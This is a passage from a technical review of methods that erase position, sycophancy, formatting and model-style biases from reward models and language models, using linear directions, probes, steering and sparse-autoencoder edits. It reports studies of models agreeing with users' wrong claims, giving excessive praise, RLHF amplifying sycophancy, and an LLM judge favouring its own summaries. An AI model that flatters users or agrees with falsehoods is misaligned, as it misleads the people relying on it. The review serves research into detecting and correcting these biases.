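DeBERTa, which strongly favoured the last option, improved the most, even though the classifiers discussed earlier detected position only weakly in its hidden states. Position was easiest to detect in Skywork-Qwen-8B, and one removal nearly erased the signal, but the bias hardly changed. The bias in Skywork-Llama-8B didn't change at all.

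Removing the position directions cut Skywork-Llama-8B's average gap on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 11.9, so they clearly affect its score. This doesn't fit the possible explanation that the reward head ignores them.

A better explanation is the way the pairs are built. Fein and colleagues also tested options listed in a sentence, using a direction that contrasts the same right answer listed first and listed last in the prompt. Because the two prompts differ, the resulting shift may affect every answer to a prompt equally. Such a shift is easy to detect, but it cancels when the reward model compares answers to the same prompt.

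Suppose the right answer scores 5 and a wrong one scores 4 when the right answer comes first, but they score 3 and 3.5 when the right answer comes last. The direction $p$ captures the right answer's 2-point drop. If the change of order also moves the wrong answer by the same amount along $p$, removing $p$ adds 2 points to both answers in the second prompt, which makes the scores 5 and 5.5. The right answer's score no longer depends on its position, but it is still lower than the wrong answer's when the right answer comes last.

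A more suitable pair compares two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the hidden state of the last-listed answer from that of the first-listed one gives one difference, and repeating this with the options swapped gives another. Averaging the two differences cancels what the prompt adds to both answers and the difference in quality between them. In the example, the first-listed answer leads by 1 point in one order and by 0.5 in the other, so the average advantage of coming first is 0.75. Removing this advantage leaves the right answer ahead by 0.25 in both orders.

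The removal also had mixed results when the options were listed in a sentence. In DeBERTa, the accuracy gap between the first and last positions fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points on GSM8K but only from 24.1 to 21.3 on BigBench. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 24.3 to 19.1 on GSM8K.

Developers can also correct for position bias without editing the model, by scoring each answer under several orders and averaging the results. Most other biases lack this remedy, which works because the developer controls the order of the options. With four options, rotating the list so that each option appears once in every place takes four times as many scoring runs. That may be practical for an evaluation but require a lot of compute during training, so a direction built from within-prompt differences would be worth trying first there.

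## Sycophancy

Users are often right, so a reward model that ignored their opinions would lose useful evidence. Ignoring the order of the options loses no evidence, because the order is unrelated to which option is right.

### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues call agreement with a false claim sycophantic and agreement with a true claim genuine. If a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What do you think?", a response of 5 is sycophantic agreement. If the user had proposed 6, a response of 6 would be genuine agreement.

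To rule out ignorance as the cause of a wrong answer, Vennemeyer and colleagues use only questions that the language model reliably answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion. The right answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as any alternative and make up at least 80% of 50 samples. A comparable test for a reward model is whether it scores the right answer highest when the prompt contains no suggestion.

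Praise, such as "You are brilliant", can accompany agreement or disagreement. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) use a contribution's quality and what one would expect of that user to estimate how much praise it deserves, and count only praise above that level as excessive. A five-year-old deserves more praise than an engineer for solving a simple sum. By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, with rates of 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry questions.

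Reward models can learn to favour agreement from annotators who favour it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation then increases sycophancy if sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring responses. The formula for the optimal policy leads to a similar condition. Let $s$ be 1 for a sycophantic response to a given prompt and 0 for any other. Then

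$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(s, r),$$

so weakening the drift penalty $\beta$ makes sycophancy more common whenever sycophantic responses score above the policy's average.

### Erasing agreement from reward models

An early attempt to correct this inside the reward model came from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy in the reward model and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward. Optimising against the new reward made several open language models less sycophantic. If such a probe reads the final hidden state along a unit vector $p$, the penalised score is

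$$w^\top h - \lambda\, p^\top h = (w - \lambda p)^\top h,$$

which is another edit of the reward head. Setting $\lambda = w^\top p$ gives exactly the projection that Fein and colleagues use.

Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is X" to each question and counted the reward model as agreeing if it scored answer X highest. They then removed a direction built from the difference between responses that repeat the user's suggestion and responses that give another answer. The before-and-after figures in the table are simple averages over the four datasets.

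| Reward model | Right agreement, known questions, before (%) | Wrong agreement, known questions (%) | Right agreement, unknown questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60.2 | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0 | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9 | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6 | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3 | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

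Wrong agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and right agreement fell in 18. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, wrong agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0% and right agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI's model on GSM8K, wrong agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% while right agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

The contrast doesn't separate agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, so erasing the direction will probably reduce agreement with right suggestions too. The test makes this loss more likely, because in both of the before-and-after columns, the user suggests an answer that the reward model would not have ranked first. Suppose agreement earns a bonus of 3 points and the user's suggestion starts 2 points behind the top answer. The suggestion wins by 1 point with the bonus and loses without it. This is true of a wrong suggestion, and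 also of a right suggestion on a question that the reward model would otherwise get wrong.

Right agreement on unknown questions would therefore fall even if the edit worked perfectly. The edit would remove useful information, because a user's opinion is evidence about which answer is right. If users are right 70% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among three wrong options, the suggested answer is seven times as likely to be right as any other. A reward model whose scores were log-odds of being right should then give the suggestion a bonus of $\ln 7 \approx 1.9$ points. A model could lose this evidence and still recognise a right answer. Measuring that ability after the removal would require the figure for right agreement on known questions, which Fein and colleagues give only for the uncorrected models.

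The loss of a uniform bonus doesn't fully explain these results. In each of the five models, agreement with correct suggestions fell by 8 to 52 points more than agreement with incorrect ones. Different starting rates may explain some of this gap, but they don't explain the result for AllenAI's model on GSM8K, where the right answer did worse both when the user suggested it and when the user suggested another answer. The direction probably carried a signal of correctness as well as agreement.

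### What an agreement direction contains

The choice of pairs determines how much correctness gets into the direction. A response can repeat the user's claim or reject it, the response can be right or wrong, and the claim can be right or wrong. Any two of these facts determine the third if there are only two possible answers. Let $a$, $t$ and $u$ be the shifts in the hidden state for repeating the claim, for a right response and for a right claim. If the four combinations are equally common, their average hidden states, measured from the overall average, are:

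| | Claim right | Claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response repeats the claim | $a + t + u$ | $a - t - u$ |
| Response rejects the claim | $-a - t + u$ | $-a + t - u$ |

Subtracting disagreement from agreement gives $2a$ if the claims are right half the time. It gives $2a + 2t$ if the claims are always right and $2a - 2t$ if they are always wrong, both of which mix agreement with correctness.

A reward model compares responses to the same prompt, so $u$ cancels. With head $w$, the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's is $2w^\top t + 2w^\top a$ when the user is right and $2w^\top t - 2w^\top a$ when the user is wrong. The next table uses $a = (1, 0)$, $t = (0, 1)$ and $w = (3, 2)$.

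| Claims in the pairs | Direction removed | Right answer's lead, user right | Right answer's lead, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 10 | −2 |
| Half right | $a$ | 4 | 4 |
| All right | $a + t$ | 0 | −2 |
| All wrong | $a - t$ | 10 | 0 |

Balanced pairs fix this reward model completely. It still ranks the right answer first when the user suggests it, because it scores that answer higher even without the suggestion. If the pairs contain only right suggestions, the model still agrees with wrong ones and loses its preference for right answers that the user suggests. This resembles what happened to AllenAI's model on GSM8K. Fein and colleagues' template for the pairs doesn't specify how often the suggestion is right, so imbalanced pairs are one possible cause of that result.

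Pairs with only wrong claims are also inadequate. Removing the difference of means between their sycophantic and right answers always makes the two equal on average, but the model should prefer the right answer.

Subtracting right agreement from wrong agreement to isolate sycophancy gives $-2(t + u)$. This difference contains the correctness signal that the reward model needs, so erasing it would make the model worse at grading.

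The example assumes that $a$ and $t$ are at right angles. If they overlap, erasing $a$ will remove some of the quality margin even with balanced pairs, and agreement is entangled in the strict sense. The published results do not show how large this overlap is in any of the five reward models.

### How language models separate the two kinds of agreement

In language models, the difference between right and wrong agreement becomes clearer with depth. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average of all other examples from the average of the examples that show it. If the four combinations are equally common, the direction for wrong agreement is proportional to $a - m$ and the one for right agreement to $a + m$, where $m = t + u$. If $a$ and $m$ are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is

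$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert m\rVert^2}.$$

The cosine of 0.99 in early layers then means that $m$ is about 7% as long as $a$, so the model represents almost nothing but agreement. By layer 25 the cosine is 0.07, which means that $m$ has grown to about 93% of the length of $a$. From layer 30 the two directions partly realign, which suggests that $m$ shrinks again relative to $a$.

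The directions for right and wrong agreement can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still share a large component. An edit along $a$ would affect both kinds of agreement at layer 25. To change only one, the edit must also use $m$.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this by steering. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering along the wrong-agreement direction changed wrong agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed no other measured behaviour by more than 1.0 point on average. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it changed wrong agreement by 7.1 points and no other measured behaviour by more than 0.6.

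These figures overstate how selective the steering was. The model knew the answers to the questions, so before steering it showed almost no wrong agreement and as much right agreement as possible. The researchers steered wrong agreement up and right agreement down. A general push towards agreement would also have raised wrong agreement without changing right agreement, which could not rise any further. Similarly, a general push towards disagreement would have lowered right agreement with little effect on wrong agreement, which was already near zero.

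Another of their tests is more convincing. They projected the directions for right agreement and praise out of the wrong-agreement direction, then steered with what was left. This still changed wrong agreement selectively. If the model had used a single axis for all agreement, almost nothing useful would have been left to steer with.

They also reduced wrong agreement on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without limiting the questions to ones the model knew. Steering away from wrong agreement lowered it from 49.8% to 45.3% of outputs, and lowered right agreement from 6.2% to 6.0%. The effect was selective but small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiments.

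The praise direction was separate from both agreement directions at every depth, with a cosine below 0.2, and a linear score could detect praise by layer 8. However, steering praise sometimes changed other behaviours too. In the Llama model, it changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. Praise was measured by having the model complete the phrase "you are" and classifying the adjective, so these results may not extend to subtler flattery.

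A single praise direction also can't distinguish deserved praise from excessive praise, since the difference depends on the user and the contribution. This may be acceptable for a reward model. Contrasting the same answer with and without a compliment would give a direction for the extra reward that compliments add. Removing that direction would leave the grading of the answer itself largely intact if the two don't overlap. Fein and colleagues tested only agreement, not praise.

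### Where the user's opinion enters

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user proposes a wrong answer. They copied the last token's hidden state from a run without the user's answer into a run with it, one layer at a time. Then they measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full recovery).

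In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery began around layer 12. In a control experiment, swapping the letters of the right option and a wrong one changed the model's answer without any opinion in the prompt, and recovery began only at layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carries the user's opinion. Disabling these heads removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and barely changed its accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in free text instead of choosing a letter. In Mistral and Gemma models, more heads contributed.

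This makes the heads a promising place to intervene, but disabling them would probably remove agreement with correct opinions as well as wrong ones. The heads act before the model has retrieved its own answer, so they are likely to pass on both. If so, disabling them would also prevent a user from correcting the model. The ablation test does not show whether this happens, because it measures only agreement with wrong opinions and accuracy with and without a wrong opinion.

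The same heads responded to differently worded opinions, as long as the user indicated a preferred answer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer and promoted another. A correction based on stated opinions may therefore not stop the model from changing its answer when the user only questions it.

### Testing both stances of a topic

A model may agree with a user because it is sycophantic or because it favors the same side regardless of what the user says. Buchan separates the two cases by presenting each topic twice, with the user taking opposite sides. A Llama model agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books to movies but usually disagreed when the user preferred movies, so it had a stable preference for books. On cats and dogs, it was sycophantic, agreeing with whichever side the user took.

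Buchan tested 25 topics this way and classed seven as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Almost all of the seven were matters of taste, such as tea versus coffee. On well-established facts, the model agreed with false claims less than 6% of the time. His main result is that steering reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with correct facts by 14%. The 89% figure is therefore mostly about opinions with no right answer, and doesn't measure the wrong agreement that Fein and colleagues tried to remove.

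The direction may have affected facts because of how he built it. On the factual topics, the model agreed with true claims and rejected false ones. Both responses are correct, so subtracting the average for rejection from the average for agreement cancels $t$ but leaves $2a + 2u$. Steering away from agreement therefore also pushes the hidden state towards that of a false claim.

The model might process both kinds of agreement the same way and still produce the difference between 89% and 14%. Buchan rules out unequal starting rates as the cause, since both groups started above 90%. But near 100%, a small difference in rates can correspond to a large difference in how strongly the model prefers to agree. Suppose the log-odds of answering "yes" are 3 for a claim about cats and 7 for the claim that the Earth is round. The agreement rates are then 95% and 99.9%. Lowering both log-odds by 5 reduces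 the rates to 12% and 88%. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, instead of counting sampled answers, would show whether this happened.

Buchan found that the lower of the model's two agreement rates for a topic predicted how much steering would affect it. This rate is high only if the model agrees with both sides. Across the 25 topics, its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.88. He then predicted the effects for 12 new topics before steering on them, and the correlation was 0.84. Part of the relationship may be mechanical, because agreement that starts near zero has no room to fall. The measurement still takes little compute and can identify topics where steering is likely to matter.

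The prompt made a bigger difference than steering. Buchan had asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, and it agreed with 93% of the claims on sycophantic topics. It agreed with only 5% under a neutral instruction and 2% when told to answer as an expert. Under the neutral instruction, steering still reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, although there was little sycophancy to remove. A correction tested only on prompts that provoke sycophancy could therefore look much safer than it is.

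### Reading a distinction and controlling it

Buchan's steering direction projected equally onto two kinds of agreement that the model's hidden states distinguish. He describes this as a gap between what can be read from hidden states and what an edit can change. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) gives further evidence that sycophancy can be read from hidden states. In four reasoning models, classifiers were 74–85% accurate at identifying the sentences where a model commits to a user's wrong suggestion.

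Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested both reading a bias from a model's hidden states and controlling it. They studied seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and a fabricated earlier answer from the model. For each cue, they took questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. They then averaged the hidden states from cases where the model gave in to the cue and subtracted the average from cases where it resisted.

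For user suggestions, the resulting direction distinguished giving in from resisting on new datasets with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.88 across five model families. Subtracting the directions, at strengths chosen to preserve at least 90% of the correct answers, corrected only 7% to 20% of the errors, averaged over cues. Random directions corrected less than 5%, so the choice of direction did matter.

Such an edit helps overall only if the model gives in often enough. In Mistral, it corrected 13.2% of the errors and lost 9.6% of the correct answers. Assuming those rates hold throughout, the edit would help overall only if the model gave in on more than 42% of the known questions. In Qwen, it corrected 20.1% and lost 5.2%, so the threshold would be about 21%.

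The directions also differed between cues. Those for relying on a fabricated earlier answer and for relying on a user's suggestion had cosines between −0.25 and 0.40, depending on the model, even though the two behaviors look similar. Susceptibility to cues can also appear before a reward model is used. In OLMo 2, whose training stages are public, the share of known questions on which the model followed the cue rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during supervised fine-tuning. If this holds for other models, correcting the reward won't remove all of a policy's sycophancy.

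If no single direction gives good control, removing or scaling several may work better. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, took the leading 100 or 150 principal components of the differences between sycophantic and honest prompts. They split each hidden state, measured from a reference mean $\mu$, into a part $z$ inside this subspace and a remainder $e$, then replaced it with

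$$\mu + \beta^2 z + \beta e.$$

Here $\beta$ is a steering strength rather than a drift penalty. Raising $\beta$ made three language models more honest, and lowering it made them more sycophantic. The average rank correlation between steering strength and honesty was 0.92, compared with −0.12 for adding a difference of means.

This is good evidence that their method controls behaviour more predictably, but weak evidence that sycophancy occupies 100 dimensions. They subtracted the average difference before computing the components, so the subspace describes how the pairs differ from each other rather than the shift they share. The method also scales everything outside the subspace. Small changes to the method had large effects. For example, replacing $\beta^2$ with $\beta^{1.5}$ lowered the correlation to 0.32. The reported rates of honesty and sycophancy don't separately measure agreement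 with users who are right.

Most of this gap between reading and control disappears at the last layer of a reward model. If a linear probe with weights $v$ separates right from wrong agreement there, adding $\lambda v$ to the head raises the score of one relative to the other, and no later layers can interfere. Control then depends on how well the probe detects the distinction. The distinction was hard to detect in Fein and colleagues' reward models, with the possible exception of Skywork-Qwen-8B.

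### Why the studies disagree

The apparent disagreement between these studies comes mostly from what they compared:

| Study | Contrast | Type of model and questions | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Repeating a suggestion, against another answer | Reward models, final layer, known and unknown questions | Both kinds of agreement usually fall |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Each behaviour, against all others | Language models, several layers, mostly known answers | Mostly selective in later layers |
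| Buchan | Agreeing, against disagreeing | Language model, layer 8, mostly opinions and facts | Large effect on opinions, smaller on facts |
| Gupta and colleagues | Giving in to a cue, against resisting | Language models, all layers, known answers | Modest recovery, with some correct answers lost |

The evidence for a separate direction is strongest for praise, although judging whether praise is excessive requires context. General agreement also appears to be linear, and later layers linearly separate right from wrong agreement when the model knows the answer. If the model doesn't know the answer, the user's opinion is entangled with useful evidence, and no choice of direction can separate the two. Different forms of pressure add further directions. None of these results requires a curved encoding.

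For reward models, it remains open whether general agreement overlaps with correctness. The following experiment would settle it for a given model:

1. Score the answers to each question without a suggestion, to determine which questions the reward model knows.
2. Add a right suggestion and a wrong one to each known question, and score a right and a wrong response to both.
3. Estimate the agreement direction from equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, and the correctness direction from the prompts without suggestions. Their cosine and their overlaps with the head predict how much quality the edit will cost.
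4. Remove the agreement direction and test new questions from several datasets, measuring right and wrong agreement separately for known and unknown questions.

Scoring the same responses with the suggestion deleted from the prompt gives a baseline with no user influence. If the edit brings wrong agreement on known questions close to zero and right agreement stays near 100%, general agreement is a removable linear bias, and any loss on unknown questions comes from ignoring the user. If right agreement on known questions falls too, the direction is entangled with correctness, and the next thing to try is an eraser that preserves a task signal, such as SPLINCE. If wrong agreement disappears in some datasets but persists in others, the bias has several directions or depends on context.

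## Format, polish and model-specific style

A reward model that favours a familiar style may be responding to markup such as bold text and lists, to a polished tone, or to wording typical of one family of language models. A script can delete markup without changing a word, and a phrase like "glad to help" is nearly as easy to delete. Wording typical of a Qwen model is much harder to isolate, because removing it means rewriting the text.

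### How much formatting people want

Readers like some formatting, so a reward model that penalises it would also be biased. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons between chatbots on compar:IA, the French government site. Bold text had the strongest association with winning a vote, at +27.0% on its own and +19.0% after controlling for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks. For lists, the figure fell from +16.8% to +6.6%, so much of the apparent preference for lists comes from other formatting used with them. Including interactions between types of formatting didn't improve the prediction of votes, which suggests that their effects are roughly additive. The well-formatted answers may also have been better in ways the analysis didn't measure.

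*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes RM-Bench, a more controlled test that has a better and a worse answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the two styles match in the Normal split, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard split. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three splits. Only one of the three style pairings in the Hard split differs in Markdown alone, so that split also measures a preference for longer answers.

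### What suppressing ten features does

SteerRM, Sun and colleagues' method based on sparse autoencoders, suppresses the ten features most consistently tied to Markdown. As the reward model processes a response, SteerRM encodes each token's hidden state at the affected layers, sets the chosen features to zero and replaces the original state with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This adds 10–15% to compute. The table gives RM-Bench accuracy, in percent, before and after suppression.

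| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (first version) | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| AllenAI, from the instruct model | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

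Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. The fall on Easy is expected because style now helps the better answer less. Normal accuracy fell in all six models, by 1.0 point on average, which is a small loss in the ability to judge content. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so the edit removed about 30% of the effect of style. Some of the remaining effect is probably a preference for length, which the method doesn't target.

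Some of the change may come from reconstructing the hidden states rather than from suppressing features. Even with no feature suppressed, passing the hidden states through the autoencoder at layers 0 to 9 changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer. A control with reconstruction alone would separate the two effects.

Choosing the features reliably seems to take several hundred pairs. With 100 pairs, six of the ten features matched those chosen with 500, but Hard accuracy in the Skywork model rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe performance as comparable from 100 pairs upwards. Features chosen from 500 RM-Bench pairs raised Hard accuracy by 13.2 points, but they were tested on the same benchmark.

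### One direction or several

Formatting appears to occupy several directions in the early layers. Sun and colleagues found separate features for bold markers, for headers and code blocks, and for code comment symbols. Most of the top 100 candidate features were in layers 1 to 3. As the number of suppressed features rose from 5 to 50 in the Skywork model, Easy and Hard accuracy moved closer together while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. Overall accuracy peaked at 30 features. The number of features is not an exact count of directions, because an autoencoder can split one direction into several features.

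By the final layer, the model may have combined many markup signals into one shift. *BiasReducer* provides some evidence for this by editing the reward heads of five models. On Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human comparisons in which style and preference conflict, removing one direction raised accuracy by 15.7 points on average, and combining several raised it by 18.0. The gains on RM-Bench's hard pairs were 6.2 and 8.3 points. One direction provided most of the improvement, but a model that penalised elaborate style would also score well on these tests. Results on pairs where the better answer has the more elaborate style would show whether the edits overcorrected.

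A direct test would use separate contrast pairs for bold, lists and headers. Pairs that remove all markup at once, like those of Sun and colleagues, can miss bias that remains for individual features. Suppose bold text earns a bonus of 2 points and lists earn 1 point, through perpendicular shifts of equal length. Removing the direction of the combined shift leaves a bonus of 0.5 for bold alone and a penalty of 0.5 for lists alone. These cancel in an answer with both, so a test on the original pairs would find no remaining bias.

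Formatting features that carry over from one model to another may need a different amount of suppression in each. Suppressing the Skywork features in the Tulu model lowered Easy accuracy to 54.2% and raised Hard accuracy to 62.3%. The Tulu model's style bias had reversed, since it did better when the better answer was plainer.

Retraining can remove more of the bias. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected a Gemma-based reward model's performance on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs to raise Hard accuracy while letting Easy accuracy fall. After retraining, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal fell by 1.5. The gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 45.2 points to 17.0. However, they used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test the result, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

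*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added a format bias to the training data. In 0.7% of the pairs, the preferred response differed from the other only by being in bold, and in another 1.4% only by being a list. These pairs were enough to make an ordinary reward model prefer bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. The paper's training method, which penalises any statistical dependence on format, reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. An earlier method that penalises only linear correlation did about as well, with 50.5% and 53.0%. For a feature that is either present or absent, zero correlation means equal average scores with and without it, so the result doesn't show how the hidden states encode format.

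### Polished tone

Evidence on polite or enthusiastic wording is thinner. Sun and colleagues added phrases such as "glad to help" to the worse answers in 200 maths and coding pairs, and the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing features for politeness raised it to 66.0%. The drop was only nine pairs, but the correction worked as intended.

Shinoda and colleagues set the neurons for certain features, including exclamation marks, to median values. This barely changed accuracy on pairs where the preferred response had fewer exclamation marks. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2% in one reward model and stayed at 85.6% in the other. *BiasReducer* did better on JudgeBiasBench, which covers biases such as an authoritative, assertive or emotional tone, raising accuracy by 6.0 points with one direction and 6.9 with several.

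These results suggest that polish may be linearly removable, but mostly on questions where tone is irrelevant. In a reply to someone who is grieving, a warm tone is part of the answer's quality, so a tone direction estimated from maths answers needs testing on emotional prompts before anyone uses it on general conversation.

### Measuring the signature of a model

Fein and colleagues measured whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it didn't write. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they computed the log-probability per byte under model $m$ and subtracted the median for the other models in a panel:

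$$s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p.$$

A positive $\Delta s_m$ means that the text is likelier under $m$ than under a typical panel model. The subtraction matters because plain, predictable wording is likely under every model. Here is an invented example with four responses:

| Response | Log-probability per byte, model $m$ | Panel median | $\Delta s_m$ | Reward |
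|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | −0.75 | +0.15 | 3 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.55 | +0.05 | 4 |
| C | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.05 | 1 |
| D | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.10 | 2 |

Response A is the most characteristic of $m$, although response B is the most probable under $m$. If A is 100 bytes long, its log-probability is 15 higher under $m$ than under the median panel model, so $m$ is about 3.3 million times as likely to produce it. The rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward is 0.6, so this reward model tends to favour the style of $m$.

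Fein and colleagues used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to apply the measure to 4,800 responses, one chosen and one rejected for each of 2,400 prompts. The table gives the rank correlations with the reward.

| Reward model | Average size, ten styles | Qwen2.5-7B | Its own base model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
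| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | not in the panel | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

Most of these correlations are weak. Even the largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward ranks. The correlations persisted when Fein and colleagues changed the panel, the type of average and the unit of length.

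Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn the styles of the language models that wrote their training data, and warn that a reward model may favour its own base model. The results give little support to the warning, because the highest positive correlation is with Qwen2.5-7B in all five reward models, including the four whose own base model was in the panel. Styles learned from training data can't explain the DeBERTa result either, because OpenAssistant released that reward model in 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed.

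Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B assigns relatively high probability to texts with features that reward models score highly for other reasons. These could include Markdown, a certain length or real quality. If a strong language model assigns good answers higher probability than weaker models do, even a perfect reward model would show a positive correlation. Fein and colleagues also pooled responses to different prompts, the same practice they criticise in length calibration. Qwen2.5-7B might be relatively good at predicting answers to coding questions, and those answers might score higher on average. That would produce a correlation even if style had no effect on the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

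Their existing data would allow a better test. For each prompt, one could compare the difference in $\Delta s_m$ between the two responses with the difference in reward, controlling for length, markup and which response was chosen. If the correlation with Qwen2.5-7B disappeared, there would be no separate signature to remove.

### Whether a linear edit could remove it

In their impact statement, Fein and colleagues argue that this bias is entangled with content and may have several nonlinear sources that depend on the prompt, so a simple global correction such as a linear probe "cannot work". However, they report no attempt to erase style from a reward model. Their only related test is weak evidence that a linear correction could work. After one round of INLP, a second classifier could detect style with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.62, but they don't describe which texts the classifiers had to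 tell apart.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Let $c$ be the covariance between the final hidden state and $\Delta s_m$. Removing $c$ from a linear reward head would eliminate the linear correlation between the score and $\Delta s_m$ on the data used to compute $c$, even if the style has many nonlinear sources. *BiasReducer* makes this kind of edit for other attributes. Each language model's style requires removing only one direction, so removing at most ten directions would eliminate the linear correlation with all ten styles. Rank correlations could remain, but they would probably be small.

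The correction can also leave the scores largely unchanged. If the ordinary correlation is also 0.37, subtracting the best multiple of $\Delta s_m$ from the score gives a new score that correlates at $\sqrt{1 - 0.37^2} \approx 0.93$ with the old one. The head edit may change the scores more, because it removes everything else along $c$.

The argument does support a weaker claim, that zero correlation may not be a good goal. If the correlation comes from quality, removing it makes the reward model worse. If the reward model favours a style in conversation and penalises it in maths, a global edit may bring the average correlation to zero but leave both biases in place. Fein and colleagues show neither for style, but both are plausible.

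The closest experiment is in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge to choose between its own summaries of news articles and those of GPT-3.5. A majority vote of three other models determined when its preference for its own summary was justified. The table shows how often each correction changed the judge's choice when the prompt hid who wrote each summary, and includes fine-tuning for comparison.

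| Correction | Unjustified choice of its own (%) | Justified choice of its own (%) | Justified choice of the other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference of means | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Adding a vector found by optimisation | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 49 | 11 | 8 |

A good correction would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the others. Barzdukas and colleagues infer that self-preference has several directions or a nonlinear encoding. A simpler explanation covers most of the result for the difference of means. They contrasted unbiased decisions with biased ones, in which the judge chose its own summary, so the vector probably encodes the choice itself as well as the bias. Adding it pushes the judge towards the other summary whether or not its own was better. This explanation doesn't cover the 23% of cases that changed in the opposite direction,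 which may reflect a more general disturbance.

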